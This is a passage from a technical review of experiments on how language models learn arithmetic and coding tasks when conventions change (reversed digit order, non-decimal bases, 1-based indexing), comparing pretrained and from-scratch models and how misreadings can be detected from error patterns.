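Zhao and colleagues describe the same kind of clue, in which a higher digit reveals a carry. Bachmann and Nagarajan treat it as a possible distraction from the real procedure, while Zhao and colleagues treat it as a step towards learning the lower digits. Reversed answers were also faster to learn in one experiment and slower in the other.

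The number of operands may explain part of the difference. In a reversed answer, the model writes the units digit first, without any earlier answer digits to help. That digit depends on one of 100 possible pairs of units digits when there are two numbers, but one of 10,000 combinations when there are four, so a model may need the higher digits much more in the second case. If so, the ordinary format has an advantage on long lists of numbers that it lacks on the two-number problems in the 2024 experiment.

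### How exact match can make progress look sudden

A model can also improve steadily while its exact-match curve stays flat and then shoots up. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, give a simple reason. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets an answer of L digits completely right with probability

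p^L

Suppose that digit accuracy rises by exactly 10 percentage points every 1,000 steps:

| Training step | Digit accuracy, per cent | Exact match on 3 digits, per cent | Exact match on 10 digits, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 21.6 | 0.6 |
| 2,000 | 70 | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| 3,000 | 80 | 51.2 | 10.7 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 72.9 | 34.9 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On ten-digit answers, exact match rises by less than 11 points in the first 3,000 steps and by 89 points in the last 2,000. The model did not change suddenly, and it never had a wrong reading of the task. A small test set makes the rise look even more sudden. At step 0, the model would get about one problem right in a test of 1,000, and many plots would show this as zero.

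Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models of different sizes. On four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, exact-match accuracy seemed to jump in the largest models, but a score that gives credit for partly correct answers rose smoothly with size. With more test problems, even the small models did better than chance. The same arithmetic applies to a single model at different stages of training.

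The errors in a real sum aren't independent, because a single missed carry can spoil several digits. Also, not every jump comes from the choice of score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two multiple-choice tests began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even on continuous scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained addition models with different random seeds and measured the largest loss on any single token of the answer. This measure is also continuous, but the results still fell into separate clusters. In Gopalani and Hu's experiments, the training loss itself fell suddenly.

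Clusters of this kind are a particular problem when each point on the learning curve is a separate model. If one seed succeeds and another fails, the curve can appear to jump between two amounts of training data even though only the seed caused the difference.

### Telling a misreading from staged learning

An accuracy curve that plateaus and then rises steeply could mean that the model misread the task at first, but the model may also have lacked a carry rule, learned attention slowly, relied on a shortcut that uses correct prefixes, or improved steadily in ways a strict score didn't register. A subtraction curve that starts low and rises steeply is equally ambiguous. The most useful curve would show how often, at each training step, the wrong answers match those that a particular misreading would produce.

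If the misreading comes from pretraining, answers that match it should be common from the first steps and then decline. Early on, the model should answer 1375 to the reversed problem 721+654 and correctly solve 321+654, where both readings give the same answer. A model that learns in stages from random weights is unlikely to write 1375 at the start. It should initially fail on both problems and improve on the second as it learns to add single columns.

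A wrong reading can also develop during training, but the share of answers that match it then rises before it falls. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model from scratch to sort numbers of three and four digits. Given 2774, 524, 996 and 875, it often put 2774 first, because it compared the leading digits and ignored the lengths. On problems designed to expose this mistake, the error rate rose to 78 per cent at step 150, then fell as the model learned to combine length with leading digits. The model was in effect lining up the numbers on the left, which it could not have learned from pretraining because it had none. An initial rise in matching answers therefore points to a shortcut learned from the fine-tuning data.

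Problems with numbers of different lengths and no carries, such as 32+654, are best for telling ordinary addition apart from a missing carry rule, because a model can solve them as soon as it learns the new alignment.

The size of the errors can also suggest whether the model misread the task. In the sums of four numbers, Zhao and colleagues found that the model's wrong answers were scattered around the correct total and moved closer to it as training continued. A misreading usually produces an answer much further away. For example, where the correct total is 583, the output 1375 stands for 5731 when read as a reversed number.

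| Measurement over training steps | Misreading from pretraining | Staged learning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that match ordinary addition but are wrong | Common at the start, then fewer | Rare throughout |
| Accuracy where the two readings agree | High from the start | Low at first, then rising |
| Accuracy on unequal lengths without carries | Near zero until the model changes its reading | Rises once the model aligns the digits |
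| Distance of wrong answers from the correct total | Often very large | Can shrink gradually |

These measurements have to begin before the first training step and continue at short intervals. A confident misreading could disappear within the first few batches, and testing the model only once per epoch would then miss it.

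## Experiments that change the digit order of a pretrained model

A new digit order can hurt a pretrained model in two ways. It may slow learning in the way any unfamiliar format does, such as a new tokenizer or extra punctuation, by making the model's existing skills less useful. Or it may cause a specific misreading, in which the model keeps doing ordinary arithmetic and gives the ordinary answers. Both lower accuracy, which is nearly all that the published experiments report. Their results also differ on whether accuracy falls. Reversed digits helped Llama 2 in the 2024 experiment, helped GPT-3 with addition but not with subtraction, and greatly reduced Llama 3.1's accuracy.

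### Small models that switch formats

Lee and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using their small transformer. They trained separate copies on three-digit addition in four formats: ordinary sums, sums with reversed answers, a simplified scratchpad that lists each digit and carry before the answer, and a detailed scratchpad that spells out every step. They then fine-tuned each copy on four-digit addition in each format. They also trained models from random weights on the same four-digit tasks, for a total of twenty combinations.

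Models needed the fewest training steps to learn when the format stayed the same. Lee and colleagues also report that models that switched formats often did worse than models that started from random weights.

The model trained on detailed scratchpads had the most trouble switching. Lee and colleagues suggest that it had to "unlearn" its old format. It had learned to write letters and brackets, so it tended to keep writing them when the new task called for digits alone. This habit is easy to see in the output. A model that switches from ordinary to reversed answers may have an equally strong habit, but it writes digits in both formats, so detecting the habit requires checking which digits it wrote.

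This experiment also lengthens the numbers from three digits to four, and part of the disruption occurs even when the format stays the same. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary-format model on four-digit sums in the same format, it completely lost the ability to add shorter numbers. The model with reversed answers kept some of its ability on one- and two-digit sums.

Unlike the ordinary examples, the reversed ones also begin and end with a dollar sign. Lee and colleagues added it because it improved accuracy, but it also marks the format as different from the first character. A misreading is less likely to last when every example is labeled this way than in the 2024 experiment, where the reversed sums look just like ordinary ones.

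### GPT-3 with reversed answers

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-3 (Ada, Curie and Davinci, from smallest to largest) through OpenAI's service. They trained each on 1,000 examples for four epochs and tested it on 1,000 others. They kept the operands in ordinary order and changed only the answers. They put spaces between the digits so that the tokenizer would treat each digit separately. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

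| Model | Addition, ordinary | Addition, reversed answer | Subtraction, ordinary | Subtraction, reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci | 34.0 | 80.9 | 84.8 | 66.0 |
| Curie | 1.4 | 12.3 | 24.1 | 6.0 |
| Ada | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

Reversing the digit order helped all three models with addition. It hurt Davinci and Curie at subtraction. Ada also did worse at subtraction, but only by 11 problems in 1,000, which could be chance. Lee and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that reversed formats gave GPT-3 worse results than ordinary ones, but their figures show this only for subtraction.

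They explain the lower subtraction score in the same way as before: GPT-3 has to adapt to the reversed format and unlearn ordinary arithmetic. But it also had to unlearn ordinary addition, and its addition score more than doubled. The explanation works only if reversal helps addition so much more than subtraction that the benefit outweighs the harm from unlearning for addition but not for subtraction.

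This is to be expected, because in subtraction even the units digit of the answer depends on which number is larger. The model still has to make that comparison first, so reversing the digits removes much less work than in addition, whether or not the model has to unlearn the usual digit order.

A control without pretraining would help separate the two. Lee and colleagues did train their small model on subtraction in both digit orders, but with 10,000 examples instead of 1,000, so its results don't transfer directly to GPT-3.

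#### What a misreading could score

When only the answer's digits are reversed, a model that still writes the answer in the usual order is right only if its digits read the same in both directions. With random three-digit operands, this happens in 4.6 per cent of additions and up to 11.9 per cent of subtractions. The subtraction figure is higher partly because small differences such as 7 have only one digit. It falls to 6.0 per cent if the format also moves the minus sign to the end, because the model then gets every negative answer wrong.

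Davinci scored 66.0 per cent on reversed subtraction, so it had clearly learned the new order for most problems by the end of training. Even if it made no other mistakes, at most about 39 per cent of its answers could have been in the old order. Curie's score of 6.0 per cent doesn't show whether it had learned the new order. It would have scored about 3 per cent if it had calculated as accurately as it did in the ordinary format but always written the answer in the old order.

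The difference between 4.6 and 11.9 per cent is far too small to turn a gain of 46.9 points into a loss of 18.8. Fewer examples contradict a misreading in subtraction, so it would last longer there, but only by about 8 per cent in the simple model of competing readings described earlier.

#### Other unfamiliar formats

With the simplified scratchpad, the model writes its final answer in ordinary digit order. Davinci scored 88.7 per cent on addition in this format but 15.4 per cent on subtraction, compared with 66.0 per cent on subtraction with reversed answers. A format can therefore severely reduce subtraction accuracy even when the model doesn't have to reverse its final answer. With detailed scratchpads, Davinci scored 99.5 per cent on both operations.

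The gain on addition is also hard to interpret because Davinci scored only 34 per cent in the ordinary format, which Lee and colleagues don't explain. All three models did much better at ordinary subtraction than at ordinary addition. The small model trained from scratch did about as well on both, scoring 84.1 per cent on addition and 80.0 per cent on subtraction when it learned each operation separately. Something other than digit order may have lowered Davinci's addition score, and the dollar signs in the reversed format may have helped to correct the problem. Spaced digits are also rare in ordinary text, so even the "ordinary" condition was partly unfamiliar to the model.

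### Llama 3.1 with every number reversed

Yang and colleagues found the largest loss. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on all 41 tasks in their benchmark together, using 100,000 examples for each task and length. The tasks include arithmetic on whole numbers, decimals and fractions, as well as finding the larger of two numbers and counting digits. They used LoRA with rank 128, which means that one of the two thin matrices it trains has 128 columns and the other has 128 rows.

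They then tried to improve on this with changes that had helped small models. Llama 3.1 normally reads digits in groups of three, so one change was to give each digit its own token. Another was to reverse the whole numbers, operands and answers alike. A third was to remove the position encoding, the part of the model that represents how far apart two tokens are. These are the exact-match scores, in per cent:

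| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Whole numbers, 1–4 digits | Whole numbers, 5–8 digits | Decimals, 1–4 digits | Decimals, 5–8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 95 | 38 | 90 | 47 |
| Fine-tuned, original tokens | 95 | 65 | 96 | 71 |
| Fine-tuned, one token per digit | 93 | 59 | 33 | 30 |
| One token per digit, reversed | 40 | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| No position encoding, original tokens | 67 | 4 | 37 | 6 |
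| No position encoding, one token per digit, reversed | 89 | 35 | 81 | 38 |

All figures are for addition. The third and fourth rows differ only in digit order, and accuracy on short whole numbers falls from 93 to 40 per cent between them. Yang and colleagues conclude that such changes may disrupt the model's established behaviour or conflict with its existing knowledge. They don't try to separate the general disruption from the specific conflict.

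Reversing decimals did not lower accuracy, which makes a conflict over digit order look less likely as the main cause. The reversed format flips only the part before the decimal point, so 583.27 becomes 385.27. This should be especially awkward, since a carry from the tenths must now skip the hundreds and tens to reach the units. Yet accuracy on short decimals was 33 per cent before the reversal and 35 per cent after it. The change of tokenizer had already cut accuracy from 96 to 33 per cent, which may have hidden any further loss.

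The last row is even harder to explain as a simple conflict. Without position encoding, the model solved 89 per cent of the short reversed sums, so it can learn reversed addition with LoRA. The table has no matching run with ordinary numbers and one token per digit, so it doesn't show whether reversal helped or hurt in that setting.

One possible explanation is that the way Llama adds depends on the distances between digits. Yang and colleagues found that, in their small models, the same type of position encoding encouraged rules tied to the length of the numbers. Accuracy on addition fell from nearly 100 per cent on eight-digit numbers, the longest in training, to zero on nine-digit ones. Reversing numbers of different lengths changes which digits belong together, so a rule based on distance would pick the wrong ones. Removing the position encoding would break that rule and force the model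 to learn another. This is a guess, but if it is right, most of the errors in the fourth row should be on numbers of unequal length.

#### Comparison with the known misreadings

The scores in the fourth row are too high for a model that always misread the task. In these problems, the shorter number has at least half as many digits as the longer one. Ordinary addition would correctly answer 5 to 17 per cent of the short reversed sums, depending on how many one-digit and two-digit problems the test includes. It would correctly answer less than 1 per cent of the sums of five to eight digits, but the model scored 20 per cent on them. Lining up the numbers on the left and carrying in the wrong direction would correctly answer 19 to 32 per cent of the short sums and 6 to 8 per cent of the longer ones, but the model scored higher than that too.

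The model must therefore have added many reversed numbers correctly. But it also got 60 per cent of the short sums wrong, and any share of those errors could be misreadings. Fine-tuning had not removed the problem even at the shortest lengths. Yang and colleagues found no length at which the model stayed above 90 per cent accuracy on reversed whole numbers, while with ordinary numbers and the same tokens it did so up to four digits.

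#### The from-scratch comparison

It is tempting to blame pretraining for the loss because reversal helped Yang and colleagues' small models, which had none. They trained these models on one task at a time, with numbers of one to eight digits, and then tested them on longer numbers:

| Task | Length | Ordinary, per cent | Reversed, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 9 digits | 98 | 100 |
| Addition | 10 digits | 32 | 80 |
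| Multiplication | 9 digits | 13 | 43 |
| Multiplication | 10 digits | 4 | 13 |
| Larger of two numbers | 9 or 10 digits | 100 | 100 |

These tests measure how well a model handles numbers longer than any it has seen, while Llama was tested on lengths that were in its fine-tuning data. A format could easily help a model with longer numbers without helping it at lengths it has trained on, so the contrast between the small models and Llama is weaker evidence about pretraining than it seems. A fair comparison would train a randomly initialized model on the same 41 tasks and test it at the same lengths as Llama.

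### An experiment that controlled the pretraining text

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, came closer to controlling what a model learns about numbers in pretraining. They mainly asked whether a language model can work out how zero behaves without seeing it as a number. They pretrained two GPT-2-sized models (124 million weights), one on unfiltered web text and the other on a filtered version of the same text. To filter it, they turned most numbers into words, then removed any text that still contained digits or mathematical symbols, except common dates and times. A third model had no pretraining.

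All three then trained on 10,000 problems such as 4+9−8+8=13. Each problem had two to four single-digit numbers, and zero appeared only as the last digit of answers like 10. The test problems all involved zero. In the main experiment, Zeng and colleagues kept the answers in ordinary digit order because they thought reversing them might limit the value of pretraining. To check, they repeated many of the tests with reversed answers.

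They predicted something close to the mismatch hypothesis, that the model pretrained on ordinary numbers would lose some of its advantage when the answers were written backwards. Instead, its advantage over the model pretrained on filtered text grew slightly. The paper shows this change in plots but doesn't give a number for its size.

This is the only one of these experiments that varies how much arithmetic a model has read, but it gives models few chances to misread the digit order. The operands are single digits, so they look the same in both conditions. The answers range from −27 to 36, and only about a third of those in training have two different digits. Reversal leaves the rest unchanged, as in 4+9−8=5 and 9+2=11. The gap is also between models that all failed at the main task, since none of them learned to handle zero from training data that lacked it.

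The other comparison in the reversed tests went the opposite way. With answers in ordinary order and a few problems with zero in the training data, the model pretrained on filtered text needed about 48.5 per cent fewer of these problems than the model without pretraining to reach the same accuracy. With reversed answers, its advantage seems to have been smaller, although the sentence reporting this is garbled. A conflict over digit order is an unlikely cause, because this model had read hardly any digits. However, it had read many number words, which also put the largest part first in English, as in "five hundred and eighty-three".

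Tokenization also complicates the result, because each digit in the arithmetic problems had its own token. GPT-2's tokenizer doesn't split longer numbers this way in ordinary text. Zeng and colleagues note that this difference may have hurt performance in both conditions for the model trained on unfiltered text.

### Why the results differ

The four studies of pretrained models differ in so many ways that no two of them isolate a single cause:

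| Study | What they reversed | Tokens for digits | Tasks learned together | Training examples | Effect of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang-Li and colleagues, Llama 2 | All numbers | One per digit throughout | One or three | 5,000 per operation | Better |
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-3 | Answers | One per digit, because of added spaces | One | 1,000 | Addition better, subtraction worse |
| Yang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | All whole numbers | Groups of three in pretraining, then one per digit | 41 | 100,000 per task and length | Whole numbers worse, decimals unchanged |
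| Zeng and colleagues, GPT-2 size | Answers | GPT-2's tokens in pretraining, then one per digit | Two | 10,000 | Slightly larger advantage for the model that had read numbers |

The amount of data doesn't explain the pattern. Llama 3.1 had by far the most data and showed the largest loss, while Llama 2 reached 98.8 per cent on reversed addition after training on 5,000 sums.

The choice of which numbers to reverse doesn't explain the difference in results either, because Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 both had all their whole numbers reversed and reacted in opposite ways. Reversing only the answer should be easier for a model to adapt to, since it can still read the operands as it always has. But *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) points out that reversing everything has an advantage too, because carries then run from left to right through the operands, in the same direction as the model writes.

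The tokenizer is a better candidate. Llama 2 had learned all its arithmetic one digit at a time, so reversal changed only the order of familiar tokens. Llama 3.1 had to learn a new order and new tokens together, because 583 had been a single token in pretraining and the model had rarely had to treat 5, 8 and 3 as parts of one number. Zeng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reversing only the answers helped the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, so that family has benefited from both kinds of reversal. But the change of tokens alone lowered Llama 3.1's score by only two points on short whole numbers, so the tokenizer could explain the loss only if the two changes do much more harm together than separately.

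Training on many tasks may add to the difficulty, because some of the 41 tasks become harder when the digits are reversed. To find the larger of two numbers, for example, a model has to compare the most significant digits, which now come last. The training data is also inconsistent, since decimals use one digit order before the point and another after it. Yang and colleagues kept the version of each model with the lowest validation loss, which may not be the version that adds best.

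LoRA may be a cause, but no study has compared it with full fine-tuning on the same reversal. LoRA is unlikely to lack the capacity for reversed addition, because Llama 3.1 reached 89 per cent without position encoding.

A model's starting accuracy also matters. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 solved 95 per cent of short sums, so a format that makes addition easier could hardly improve on that. Davinci solved 2 per cent, and Llama 2 solved only 63.3 per cent of additions even after fine-tuning on ordinary numbers. These two models had more room to improve, and they gained more. But starting accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 also had plenty of room to improve on sums of five to eight digits, and its accuracy there fell by 39 points.

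These results support the idea that pretrained models generally lose accuracy when they have to adapt to a change from pretraining. Llama 3.1 lost accuracy when its tokens or its position encoding changed, even with the digits in ordinary order, and GPT-3 did badly at subtraction with a scratchpad whose final answer was in ordinary order. Reversing the digits can lower accuracy further, as it did on whole numbers. All of these results can be explained without assuming that the model read the reversed task as ordinary arithmetic.

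### Checking the wrong answers

A misreading would be visible in the individual answers, but none of these studies sorted its errors by digit order. Lee and colleagues report totals for GPT-3. Yang and colleagues report exact match for the fine-tuned Llama models, although their benchmark also measures digit accuracy and answer length. Length would help identify misreadings, because ordinary addition often produces an extra digit.

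Zeng and colleagues published the kind of error analysis needed here, but for a different question. They removed one digit at a time from the training problems, then tested the model on problems containing that digit. For each wrong answer, they replaced the missing digit with another and recalculated the problem to see whether the result matched the model's answer. When the missing digit was 7, treating it as a 6 accounted for 88.6 per cent of the errors on problems that contained it. When it was 8, treating it as a 7 accounted for 88.2 per cent. These figures come from a single training run, but they identify the specific mistake behind most of the errors, which a low score alone would not.

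The same method would work for digit order, where the predicted wrong answers are the ones ordinary addition would give. Scattered errors that don't match those answers would suggest a general problem with the format.

Zeng and colleagues used another method that could provide a control. They also tested two larger models that had seen arithmetic in pretraining, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, and gave them new tokens for the digits and symbols, with starting values drawn at random around the average of the existing tokens. The models had never seen the new token for 7 in ordinary sums. If a model learns reversed addition faster with new tokens than with its old ones, what it learned about the old tokens is probably interfering. If it learns more slowly, its knowledge of ordinary digits must help more than it hurts.

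*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) includes sums with reversed answers in its tests of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, with 64 problems each for two-, four- and six-digit numbers. The prompt tells the model to write the digits from right to left, and there is no fine-tuning. This tests whether the model can follow a stated convention, whereas the mismatch hypothesis concerns a convention it must infer from examples. The reversed and standard conditions also use different problems, so a small difference in accuracy may come from the problems themselves.

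Dalton also searched about 2.6 million public records from the later stages of Olmo 3's training for the sums in the standard test. The search found 76 of the 98 distinct two-digit sums, but only one of the four-digit sums and none of the six-digit ones. A recent model may therefore have memorized many short sums, which would let it give the ordinary answer without calculating. For example, the correct output for the fully reversed problem 27+15 is 321 (72+51=123, reversed), but a model that has memorized 27+15=42 could write 42. Longer numbers would make it easier to tell a misreading from recall.

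Looking inside a model gives weaker evidence than checking its answers. Dalton could read the carries from Olmo 3's internal activity with a simple classifier, but attempts to change a carry there rarely had the expected effect. One method produced the predicted answer in 12.5 per cent of 64 problems at best, and another never did. Similarly, finding the ordinary sum inside a model wouldn't prove that its answer came from that sum. When only the answers are reversed, researchers can do the check without a classifier by reversing each wrong answer and seeing whether it is now correct.

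## Other conventions that models carry over from pretraining

Writers rarely state the conventions they follow. Numbers are in base ten unless the writer says otherwise, and most code counts list positions from 0. A model that has learned such a convention may keep applying it to a task that uses a different one, and some of its answers will still be right.

Number base is the convention most similar to digit order. In base nine, the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when its sum reaches 9. So 14+23=37 in both bases, but 17+25 is 42 in base ten and 43 in base nine. For two random two-digit numbers, decimal addition gives the right base-nine digits in 24.3 per cent of cases, according to an original calculation. This is close to the 24.4 per cent of reversed two-digit sums that need no carry. Each further digit multiplies the share by 0.556 for base nine and by 0.55 for reversed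 sums.

### Fine-tuning in another number base

Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, fine-tuned a pretrained T5 model with 220 million weights for 100 epochs on 1,000 additions, all in one base and with numbers up to the size of a 15-digit decimal number. They repeated each run with five different training sets and compared the results with those of models that started from random weights.

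| Base | Pretrained, per cent correct | From scratch, per cent correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 99.3 | 0.0 |
| 19 | 97.6 | 0.0 |

T5's training data must have contained far more decimal sums than base-3 sums, yet the model did slightly better in base 3. It can't have achieved that score by adding the base-3 numbers as if they were decimal. Numbers of this size have about 31 digits in base 3, so a sum almost always contains a carry, and decimal addition would then give the wrong answer.

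Base 19 is the only base in which T5 did worse than in base ten, and a decimal misreading is probably not the cause there either. Base 19 needs nine digits that base ten lacks, so hardly any problem of this size looks like a decimal sum. Base 19 may simply be harder, since it has 361 pairs of digits to learn instead of 100. The models without pretraining failed in every base, so their results don't show how much harder it is.

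These scores were measured at the end of training, so they don't rule out an early misreading, but they show that pretraining on decimal numbers helped much more than it hurt. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that the benefit can't come from simple memorization, since T5 is unlikely to have seen many sums in base 3 or 19.

All four bases also used reversed answers, but the format labelled every digit with its place. In ordinary order, 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". With these labels, a model is unlikely to mistake the digit order.

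In a separate experiment on decimal numbers, Nogueira and colleagues compared ordinary and reversed digit order in four sizes of T5, each trained for 100,000 steps. On lengths the models had trained on, addition was at least 99.8 per cent correct in both orders. Neither order was consistently better for subtraction. The smallest model scored 93.4 per cent with reversed answers and 83.0 with ordinary ones, while the 770-million-parameter model scored 94.7 and 98.2. Reversed order did worse on longer numbers. After training on up to 50 digits, the 220-million-parameter model solved 86.2 per cent of 60-digit additions in ordinary order and none in reversed order. In this part of the study, the models often failed because they skipped digit places in the middle of the answer, an error that misreading the digit order would not produce.

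#### A base that the model has to infer

A long number made up only of 0s, 1s and 2s hardly looks like ordinary decimal text. Base nine is harder to spot, because the only digit it lacks is 9. Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, used it for a task in which the decimal answer is usually wrong. They converted 4,000 arithmetic and algebra problems to base nine, along with worked solutions, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral 3 3B on them without mentioning the base. One problem is

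(153 − 140) + (−3 − (−2 − (−8)))

which equals 4 in base ten and 3 in base nine.

They first removed the problems that a model could get right without noticing the base. Out of 8,432, they dropped 953 because a program that solved them as decimal problems got the accepted answer. They dropped another 1,154 because the conversion left the question unchanged or because a model could answer by copying a number or writing zero. Treating the problems as decimal would therefore have given the right answer on between 11 and 25 per cent of the original set, apart from any that the program couldn't parse.

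Before training, Qwen solved 13.5 per cent of the filtered base-nine problems and Ministral 12.4 per cent, compared with 91.4 and 82.4 per cent of the ordinary versions. The filter kept problems that the program couldn't parse, so the decimal answer may still be right on some of them, which could account for part of the base-nine scores.

A second task has a better control. The models read a chain of clues about where things are on a grid and work out the coordinates of one of them. Directions have their ordinary meaning in one version, and in the other Zuin and colleagues rotate them all 90 degrees clockwise, so that "down" means left. The questions are identical, and only the answers and worked solutions change. No chain leads back to its starting point, so the two readings always give different answers, and the ordinary reading scores zero on the rotated version. Qwen started at 26.2 per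 cent on the ordinary version and 1.5 on the rotated one, and Ministral at 19.6 and 0.8.

These models can learn the new conventions, but how well they do so depends on the training method. In self-distillation, a copy of the model is given the worked solution and acts as a teacher, correcting the student model token by token. The corrections can apply to answers generated by either the student or the teacher. On the base-nine and rotated-compass tasks, training on the teacher's answers raised final accuracy by a median of 8 points more than training on the student's. On tasks that fit the model's existing habits, including the ordinary compass, the choice made little or no difference.

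Zuin and colleagues explain that the student's own answers stay close to what it already does, so training seldom reaches text that needs the new behaviour. For example, a student that begins a solution in base ten gets its corrections in the middle of a decimal calculation. The two compass tasks use the same questions, so difficulty alone can't explain the contrast between them. This is good evidence that a conflict with pretraining can itself slow learning.

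It applies less well to the fine-tuning that Zhang-Li and colleagues used, in which the model always trains on correct text. Zuin and colleagues also tried that method, and their models learned more from it on both conflicting tasks than from any form of self-distillation, though it lowered their scores on general benchmarks by between 3 and 21 points. The accuracy figures also don't show how many of the wrong answers were the decimal ones, or how quickly those disappeared.

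### Number bases named in the prompt

Most other evidence comes from models not fine-tuned on the new convention. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took eleven tasks that models do well, changed one default in each and described the change in the prompt. Only the prompt differs, so the results show how strongly a trained model defaults to a convention, but not how training would replace it.

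Researchers gave GPT-4 and three other models 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases. They left out every problem for which adding in base ten gives the same digits as the correct answer. Without that filter, a model that added in decimal despite the instruction would have scored about 24 per cent in base nine. On the filtered problems, where decimal addition scores zero, GPT-4 scored 23.4 per cent in base nine when it answered directly.

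| Base | Direct answer | Step by step | Step by step, 16 worked examples | Naming the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

All figures are percentages for GPT-4. The last column gives results for a test of whether the model understood the instruction, in which it had to name the number that follows another, such as 20 after 18 in base nine. GPT-4 mostly passed, so it usually knew what the base meant, but it still got the sums wrong. It did better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, which Wu and colleagues attribute to how often bases 8 and 16 occur in text.

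Worked examples raised accuracy in base nine from 38.6 per cent with no examples to 67.0 with two and 85.8 with eight, after which it levelled off. In bases 11 and 16, a single example lowered GPT-4's accuracy, perhaps because these bases use letters as digits.

#### What the wrong answers look like

Low accuracy in an unfamiliar base doesn't show that the model added in base ten. Wu and colleagues released the models' responses, so one could check by counting the decimal sums among them. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, a 2026 paper that reuses their prompt, prints several responses from later models to 66+50 in base seven. One gives 116, the decimal sum, and others give the correct 146.

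*Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) reports a different kind of error. Asked for 411+421200 in base five, DeepSeek-V3 answered 422211. The correct answer is 422111, and decimal addition gives 421611. The model carried where base five requires it but got one digit wrong. The score alone would not distinguish this error from the answer 116.

Repeated attempts are another way to tell a fixed misreading from an occasional slip. Suppose one model uses the right base at random in a quarter of its attempts, and another always uses it on a quarter of the problems and never on the rest. Both score 25 per cent on the first attempt. After 32 attempts, the first will have solved nearly every problem at least once, but the second only a quarter of them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*,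 ran 32 attempts per problem on eight reasoning models in bases 7 and 10. They found that similar accuracy on the first attempt can accompany very different shares of problems solved after many attempts. That pattern can have other causes, such as a few problems being too hard.

Newer models have less trouble with unusual number bases. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) tested four OpenAI models on problems in several bases, and GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem. Even a model that can follow an unusual base could take time to infer one from fine-tuning examples, which Qwen and Ministral had to do.

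### Code, drawings and directions

Python calls the first item of a list item 0. Wu and colleagues invented a language called ThonPy, which is identical except that it counts from 1, and asked models to write short programs in it to solve HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests. The standard Python solution still passes the tests when run as ThonPy for 111 of the problems, but a model has to change its indexing to solve the other 53.

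This can separate two effects that the digit-order experiments mix together. If an unfamiliar format merely disrupts a model, accuracy should fall on both groups. If the model keeps using the familiar convention, accuracy should fall only where the conventions differ. Wu and colleagues report scores for all 164 problems and for the 53, and the scores for the other 111 can be calculated from these. The table gives the percentage of programs that pass on a single attempt.

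| Model | 111 problems where the Python solution works in both: Python | ThonPy | 53 problems where it fails in ThonPy: Python | ThonPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 81.4 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.1 | 49.8 | 68.9 | 25.1 |
| Claude 1.3 | 56.6 | 51.0 | 47.6 | 15.7 |
| PaLM-2 | 26.4 | 27.2 | 29.2 | 7.4 |

GPT-4 lost 8 points on problems where the old indexing habit does no harm and 42 points on the 53 problems where it does. Claude and PaLM-2 show the same pattern. GPT-3.5 lost 26 points even on the first group, so much of its loss was general or came from changing indices that it should have left alone. A perfect Python programmer who ignored the instruction would score 68 per cent on the full set, and GPT-4 scored 68.2, so only its score on the 53 problems shows that it adapted at all.

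The two languages agree even more often when the task is to predict a given program's output. Only 113 of 969 test cases have different outputs in the two languages, so ignoring the change would lead to wrong answers on at most 12 per cent of cases. On those 113, GPT-4's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning fell from 73.5 per cent in Python to 24.8 per cent in ThonPy.

Models also make this mistake in ordinary programming. *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (2024) has a category for programs that assume one indexing system, often counting from 0, when the problem specifies another. This category accounts for 2.5 per cent of the mistakes.

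Drawings show the same split as code. Wu and colleagues asked models to write programs that draw objects upside down, and human judges assessed the results. For objects with no natural way up, an ordinary drawing is still acceptable, and GPT-4's score fell only from 76.2 to 63.3 per cent when the drawing had to be upside down. For objects with a natural way up, such as a house, it fell from 93.1 to 41.2 per cent. In some of these drawings, GPT-4 correctly moved a test line to the bottom of the picture but left the house upright.

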